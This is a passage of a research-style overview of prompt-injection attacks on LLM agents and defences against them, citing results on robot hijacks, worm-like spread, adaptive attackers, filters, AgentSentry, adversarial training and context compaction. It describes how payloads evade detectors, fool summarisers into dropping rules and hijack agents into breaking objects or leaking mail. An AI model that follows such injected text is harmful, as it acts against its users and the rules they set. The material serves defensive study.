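*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) comes closest to a direct measurement. It had one, two or three simulated kitchen robots, all controlled by GPT-4o-mini, put food in a fridge. The attack was a fake kitchen notice claiming that a mug and an egg were contaminated and had to be broken. With one robot, 70 percent of the intended breakages happened. With two robots and the notice in only one robot's observations, 80 percent did. With three, the attack worked at least partly in every run. Five runs per condition are too few to show whether the number of robots matters.

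The tests are more informative about how the attack spread. By default, a single model call received every robot's observations in a fixed order and chose all their actions. With two robots, the second joined in the breaking in all five runs when the notice was in the first robot's observations, but the first never joined in when the notice was in the second's. With three robots, a notice in the first robot's observations affected each of the others in 60 percent of runs, and a notice in the last robot's observations affected neither of the others. The fall from 100 to 60 percent is probably noise rather than a sign that larger teams dilute an attack, because a repeat of the two-robot test also gave 60 percent.

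These robots weren't truly separate agents, since they shared a context whenever the model chose their actions. When Nagaraja and colleagues gave each robot its own model call, the second robot never joined in (0 of 5 runs, compared with 8 of 10 in the two shared-call tests combined). That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Separate calls also stopped the hijack from spreading among three robots, but they didn't protect a robot that read the notice itself.

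The robots still shared a memory, and the researchers eventually got an attack through it. They rewrote the notice so that breaking the egg seemed to protect the food the second robot was carrying. The claim entered the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in the second robot's reasoning in four. In one run, that robot finished its own task and then broke the egg.

Other studies let payloads spread through much larger groups, though the agents are peers rather than workers under a lead agent. According to *Mind Viruses* (2026), if an infected agent passes on a payload with probability p at each contact, the payload tends to keep spreading when agents have more than 1/p contacts, because each infected agent then infects more than one other on average. At 16 percent, the rate in one of the paper's examples, seven contacts are enough. Spread would therefore depend more on how many contacts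 each agent has than on the total number of agents.

In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a payload spread through files that 30 agents exchanged. It reached 60 to 80 percent of the agents when they ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and 90 to 100 percent when they ran on two open models. The number of infected agents grew roughly linearly, which the study attributes to how often the agents swapped files. Every group had 30 agents, so the results don't show how group size affects the risk.

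*Prompt Infection* (2024) found that payloads spread more efficiently in larger groups, but only when a trick made the agents rate the payload as an important memory. Without it, the infection soon died out. According to *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), the same research found that payloads spread faster when agents shared a full message history than when each saw only some of the messages.

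For ordinary workers under a lead agent, the number of workers probably matters less than what they read and send back. Ten workers reading ten pages each have the same total exposure as one agent reading a hundred, and with the same model they should obey injected instructions about as often. A fair test would keep the pages, payload and model fixed, divide the reading among one, two, five or ten workers, and record how many workers obey and how many of their reports mislead the lead agent.

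### The channel that decides the outcome

Injected commands spread mainly through the free text that one agent passes to another that can act on it. Boundary laundering works because untrusted text arrives as part of an instruction, and Multi-CaMeL stops it by sending that text separately. The robots' results with separate calls also fit this pattern. The shared planner sometimes put "break the mug" on the second robot's list of subtasks, but the robot ignored it because its main instruction was still to put food in the fridge.

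For false information, the worker's report to the lead agent matters more. Wang and Mannby found that models accepted the same forged report 85 percent of the time when it arrived as a worker's result and 46 percent when it came as a message from another agent. In a related test, a worker that had accepted a false claim reported it to a lead agent that had no access to the original record, and the lead agent repeated the mistake in 751 of 757 cases. When the lead agent could see the record, it made no mistakes in 780 cases.

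A strict return format can't solve this problem, because a false check-in time fits the field just as well as a true one. Letting the lead agent read the original record would help it catch the false time, but would also put the attacker's text back into its context. Wang and Mannby tested a simpler option on a small sample: warning that the files might be unreliable cut wrong answers from 15 in 40 to 1 in 40. Requiring the worker to quote the original record cut them to 3 in 40, which is not a meaningful difference from the warning at that sample size. Quotations are also free text, so relying on them to catch false reports gives injected commands a way back to the lead agent.

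## Which defences hold up when the context is long

Isolation works best for jobs that divide into pieces with short answers. An agent that has to reconcile a long email thread with three drafts of a contract needs the exact wording of all of them, probably in one context. Its protection then has to come from filters on the text, checks on its actions, extra wording in the prompt or the model's own training. Longer contexts affect each of these differently.

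### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Many defences look good against a fixed list of payloads. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve of them against adaptive attackers, who tailor the payload to the defence. In their original evaluations, most of the twelve had attack success rates near zero. An adaptive attacker writes some payloads, runs them against the defended system, scores the results, uses the scores to write better payloads, and repeats. The team automated this process in several ways and also had more than 500 people attack by hand. The next table gives the automated results for eight defences that developers use against injections.

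| Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Sandwich (repeats the user's request after the data) | above 95% |
| Spotlighting (puts markers in the prompt to separate trusted from untrusted text) | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign (training) | 96% |
| MELON (second run with the user's task hidden) | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor (detectors) | above 90% each |
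| PIGuard (detector) | 71% |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against the first two defences and 2 percent against MetaSecAlign. Sandwich, which repeats the user's task, failed because successful payloads presented the attacker's goal as a step the task required, and repeating the task does not contradict that claim. Payloads that evaded the detectors read like ordinary office policy. On a subset of scenarios, the human attackers collectively had a 100 percent success rate, compared with 69 percent for the automated search.

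These attackers could watch each failure and try again, so the rates are closer to a worst case than to an everyday risk. But an attacker can also develop a payload on their own copy of a system and post only the finished version.

Later studies found the same weakness, though not always as severe. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defended versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B. Averaged over the defences, the strongest attack's success rate was 21.7 percent with fixed attacks and 41.8 percent with adaptive ones. Current models are also vulnerable. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which resisted 87 percent of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66 percent when the attacker had the maximum number.

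Ordinary code has done better in at least one narrow job. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gave an automated attacker hundreds of rounds to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while code that checked each reply before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, code can recognise a known password much more easily than a hotel booking the user didn't want. Software that checks an agent's actions is more widely useful, but in June 2026 *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* described its resistance to strong adaptive attacks as still unknown.

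### Keeping only the relevant text

MINE, the filter built by Phan and colleagues, keeps the passages that best match the user's question, without checking them for attacks. It discards the rest, which usually include the attacker's instructions.

1. It splits the retrieved text into sentences and merges short ones until each piece, called a span, has at least 50 characters.
2. An embedding model converts the question and each span into a long list of numbers. The list works like an arrow, and texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions.
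3. MINE looks for spans whose average direction is close to the question's and that are also close to each other.
4. It keeps the best *k* spans, puts the most relevant first, and tells the model to answer only from them.

The score for a group of spans is −½ ln(1 − s²) − 0.4V, where *s* is the similarity between the question and the group's average direction, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The first term estimates how much information the question and the group share. V is the average squared distance of the spans from their average direction, so the second term lowers the score of a scattered group.

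In an invented example, a user asks when check-in starts at a Lisbon hotel, and the hotel's page has four spans. Span A gives the check-in time, B says where early arrivals can leave their bags, C describes the rooftop bar, and D is a payload about forwarding passport scans. The arrows for A, B, C and D lie in one plane, at 25, 35, 60 and 85 degrees from the question, all on the same side. If k is 2, there are six possible pairs of spans.

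| Pair kept | Similarity to question (s) | Scatter (V) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| A and C | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| B and C | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| A and D | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| B and D | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| C and D | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

A and B win, so the model never reads the payload. (A real document has far too many groups to score one by one. MINE instead gives every span an equal weight, adjusts all the weights in 20 small steps to raise the score, and keeps the k heaviest.)

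An attacker who knows this can wrap the payload in a sentence about check-in times. If that moves D to 27 degrees, the pair of A and D scores 0.82, and the payload replaces the sentence about bags.

On documents of about 4,000 words, the defence held up against fixed attack styles, none of which succeeded more than 3.31 percent of the time on any of the three models. The adaptive attack, which hides two payloads in text on the document's own topic, succeeded 4.76 percent of the time in short documents and 23.2 percent in long ones. Accuracy under that attack also fell, from 85 to 65 percent. Phan and colleagues kept 5 spans from short documents and 40 from long ones, so part of the increase in successful attacks may have occurred because a payload had more places to sit.

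MINE's response time rises slowly with document length, because k limits how much the model reads. With no attack present, MINE took an average of 0.52 seconds to answer a question about a short document and 0.78 seconds for a long one. Sandwich took 0.39 seconds for the short document and 1.13 for the long one.

The main difficulty is that these questions are narrow, and each can be answered from one sentence. A broad request such as "clear my inbox" doesn't resemble any particular email, and the emails that matter may have nothing in common. A filter that prefers spans that resemble each other could discard the one message about a burst pipe because the others are about work. Raising k would keep that message but also let more payloads through.

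Phan and colleagues also tested MINE on single tool results from InjecAgent, where attacks succeeded in 0.12 percent of valid runs on one model and 2.06 percent on another. For that test, they replaced the fixed k with a rule that keeps most of the spans, so the model's input would again grow with the document. Those results don't show how MINE would handle a broad job. Its method of splitting text also suits prose better than code or tables.

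### False alarms in long jobs

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of items in a job, just as it does with the number of segments in a document. If a detector has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each clean item, and any flag stops the agent, the chance that it stops a job with *n* clean items is 1 − 0.99^n.

| Clean items read | Jobs stopped by a false alarm |
|---|---|
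| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

To let 95 percent of the 100-item jobs finish, the detector could wrongly flag only about one item in 2,000.

Most alarms will also be false if payloads are rare. Suppose one item in 1,000 contains a payload, and the detector catches 90 percent of payloads but also flags 1 percent of clean items. Among 10,000 items, it will correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag about 100, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. Users who have to review every alarm may soon approve all the flagged items without reading them.

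Real detectors can be much worse than this. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a widely available detector built on the small language model DeBERTa wrongly intervened in 61 to 65 percent of AgentDojo jobs that contained no attack. It cut GPT-4o's task completion from 78 to 41 percent. A typical AgentDojo job takes about three tool calls, so if its errors were independent, the detector flagged more than a quarter of clean tool results.

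A detector's false alarms usually aren't independent. One that reacts to imperative sentences may flag every newsletter in an inbox and nothing in a spreadsheet. At the same average error rate, clustered false alarms stop fewer jobs than independent ones would, but they stop the same kinds of job every time. Checking only the first tool result would cause fewer false alarms but leave most of a long job unprotected.

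A false alarm does less damage if the software removes the suspicious passage and lets the agent continue, because the user loses only that passage instead of the whole job. The passage might still be important to the job.

### Testing whether a payload caused the next action

AgentSentry, a defence by Zhang and colleagues, removes suspicious text when that text seems to be influencing the agent. After each tool result, AgentSentry saves the agent's state and works out what the agent would do next under four conditions, without carrying out any of those actions.

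| | Original tool text | Cleaned tool text |
|---|---|---|
| User's real request | What the agent is about to do | Whether it would still do it |
| Diagnostic question | What the text is trying to make it do | Whether that influence has gone |

AgentSentry replaces the user's request with a diagnostic question, which asks the model whether the tool text is trying to direct the agent and, if so, in which exact words. It then deletes those words to make a cleaned version. If the agent no longer plans the same action when given the user's original request and the cleaned text, the deleted words probably caused that action. AgentSentry then keeps the cleaned text, works out a new action and continues the job.

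One test run shows why AgentSentry compares actions as well as looking for suspicious text. A user asked for a lunch appointment, and a calendar entry contained a payload about forwarding unread email. The diagnostic question exposed the payload at once, but the agent's next two planned actions, looking up a contact and creating the event, were the same with clean text. At the third step, the agent planned to read the unread email, which it did not plan to do with clean text. AgentSentry blocked that action, and the agent finished booking lunch.

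Some payloads take effect gradually, so AgentSentry also tracks how the comparisons change over the last three tool results. It records actions requested in earlier payloads, in case the agent attempts one later.

On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against AgentSentry in 949 cases on each of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max. Under attack, agents using it completed the user's task 76 percent of the time on average, compared with 49 percent without a defence. It wrongly intervened in 2 to 5 percent of jobs that contained no attack. In a separate comparison on office tasks, stopping at each alarm also blocked every attack, but agents completed 55 percent of tasks, compared with 92 percent when they continued with clean text.

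AgentSentry gave weaker protection in longer jobs. Zhang and colleagues built 96 attacks that unfold over 3 to 24 items, through delayed triggers, stored memories or instructions spread across several sources. Eleven (11.5 percent) succeeded, and AgentSentry wrongly intervened in 9 of 96 clean jobs of the same kind. Tracking the trend mattered most when the attacker made the agent collect too much information for an email the user wanted to send. Without that tracking, 43 of 48 such attacks succeeded instead of 7.

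In a small adaptive test, 19 of 36 attack variants designed around AgentSentry's weak points worked on an undefended agent, and 2 of those 19 got past the defence. Both gave a false recipient as an ordinary fact, so there was no command to delete. The variants were prepared in advance, and a search that kept revising its payloads after each failure would be a harder test.

AgentSentry roughly doubled the running time of clean jobs, from 17 seconds to 38, and increased their token use 2.5-fold. This overhead should be higher in long jobs, because there are more tool results to check and each check makes the model process a longer context.

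### Repeating the user's request

The sandwich defence adds almost no overhead and seems to help agents stay on task. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a version of it raised the share of tasks GPT-4o completed when there was no attack from 78 to 85 percent. It lowered the average attack success rate only from 26 to 19 percent on GPT-4o and from 33 to 30 percent on Qwen3-Max.

Repeating the request also lost much of its protection against Phan and colleagues' adaptive attack when the documents were long. It is worth adding for its effect on ordinary work, but developers shouldn't count on it to stop a determined attacker.

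### Training on attacks

Training is attractive for long jobs because it doesn't require a separate check on every document. In *PIPETTE* (November 2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained agents on attacks in multi-step tasks. They found that a larger collection of successful attacks isn't necessarily better for training. One automated attacker broke 69 percent of the training tasks and another broke 33 percent. After reinforcement learning, the agent trained on the first attacker's attacks was hijacked 47.5 percent of the time in the worst of three tests, compared with 27.5 percent for the agent trained on the second's. The first attacker had apparently reworded a few tricks many times.

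PIPETTE therefore rewards its attacking model for finding new strategies as well as for succeeding. Another model describes how each successful payload redirects the agent, and the software groups these descriptions into a dictionary of strategies. A payload that uses a strategy already in the dictionary earns little extra reward. The agent then trains on the collected attacks and gets a reward only if it finishes the user's task without doing the attacker's. It also gets feedback on individual words, based on whether an instruction to ignore the payload would make each word more likely than an instruction to obey it.

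He and colleagues tested the trained agents on 40 AgentDojo cases, using two search methods that could make about 250 attempts at each case. The table gives the attack success rate for the stronger method, a genetic search.

| Model | No added defence | Earlier training method | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (MetaSecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
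| gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | – | 10.0% |

The agents completed about as many clean tasks as before. But the attacker was a model with only 4 billion parameters, and it may have been too weak to find the remaining weaknesses. It broke MetaSecAlign 12.5 percent of the time, while Nasr and colleagues broke it 96 percent of the time with a similar kind of search. PIPETTE's low attack success rates would be more convincing if they stayed low against an attacker that strong.

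They also don't show that the training works in long contexts. AgentDojo's tasks are short, and MetaSecAlign resisted payloads in abstracts but not in full papers. Resistance can also depend on the channel the payload arrives through. *TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) found that the same attack succeeded 18 percent of the time as a follow-up message and 53 percent of the time in retrieved text. Training on several channels cut the success rate of one retrieval attack from 65.5 to 6.1 percent, but the test used school maths problems, which are very short.

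The obvious next step is to train on injected payloads placed at many different positions in contexts of tens of thousands of tokens. No published study seems to have done this and then tested the result at several context lengths. The closest example is Ackerman and Panickssery's training against many-shot jailbreaks, which they tested only up to 8,192 tokens.

### What happens when the agent summarises its context

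When a context gets too long, most agent software has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. It can delete the user's rules and keep the attacker's text, so shortening the context this way doesn't necessarily make the agent safer. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each new summary builds on the last and can only lose more information, so a rule is more likely to be lost the longer a job runs.

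Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then added ordinary work, and then asked for something the rule prohibited. Seven models never broke the rule when they had the full context, but they broke it 30 percent of the time after one compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary. Chen checked one model, GLM-5.1, and found that length wasn't the cause. It never broke the rule in a long context without a summary, but broke it 60 percent of the time when a summary left the rule out. Putting the rule back reduced this to zero.

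Chen's requests came from the user, so the violations weren't hijacks, but a rule against emailing strangers would also block many injected instructions. An attacker can try to get the rule deleted by hiding instructions to the summariser in a tool result. Simple versions of this attack caused no more violations than compaction alone, but an optimised version raised violations from zero to 65 percent on a model that had resisted the simple one. Copying the rules back into the context after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens, stopped the violations in the main tests.

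Compaction can also undermine software that checks the agent's actions. One such checker, Progent, reads the user's request to work out which actions it permits, such as a payment to one account. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the coding agent inserted the summary as a user message, which is where a checker like Progent looks for the user's request.

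In one test, the user had already named the account for the rent, and an attacker's notice presented a different one as an ordinary fact. The user then asked the agent to pay the rent. The checker never permitted payment to the attacker's account when it worked from the user's own words, but when it worked from a summary, it permitted the payment in 91 percent of cases with one model writing the permissions and 59 percent with another.

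Better summaries can't fully solve this. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any checker that sees only text, without a record of who wrote it. If it accepts genuine records with probability p_L and forged ones with probability p_A, then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between text containing genuine records and text containing forged ones. It is 0 if they look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap. A perfect forgery therefore gets through as often as a genuine record. Injected commands are easier to catch because a normal invoice doesn't contain instructions for an AI assistant. In their summaries, the leading models flagged commands but rarely flagged false data.

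The fix is to store the user's messages with a cryptographic tag and have the checker read those exact words while the agent reads the summary. No attacker's action went through in 40 attacked AgentDojo runs, and the design withstood eight adaptive attacks. The design doesn't help when the user leaves a detail to a document, as in "pay whatever the invoice says", unless the software can verify the document's source.

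*DefenseComposer* (2026) describes a similar problem when developers stack defences. A defence that cleans or rewrites text can remove the evidence that a later check needs to approve a legitimate action.

### Clearing old text and limiting what the agent reads

Deleting old tool results is simpler than summarising them. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) calls deletion a popular choice that performs about as well as summarisation on ordinary work. Like context minimisation, it might keep an old payload from influencing later steps, but it wouldn't stop a payload that the agent obeys immediately or has already copied into its notes. The evidence for deletion concerns performance, so its use as a defence for a single agent is still a proposal.

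A limit on how much untrusted text an agent can read before a sensitive action is also only a proposal. For example, the software could require the user's approval for any payment once the agent has read 20 outside documents. Suppose one document in 100 contains a payload and the agent obeys 10 percent of the payloads it reads. If hijacks are independent, the chance of at least one hijack is 9.5 percent after 100 documents and 2 percent after 20. The limit doesn't make the agent better at resisting a payload, and an attacker who knows about it will try to place a payload in the first 20 documents.

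Such a limit would also interrupt the broad jobs that people want to delegate, and users might approve payments by habit, as they might with false alarms. Reordering the work would avoid some interruptions. For example, if the user has already named the hotel, dates and price, the agent can book the room before it opens any reviews.
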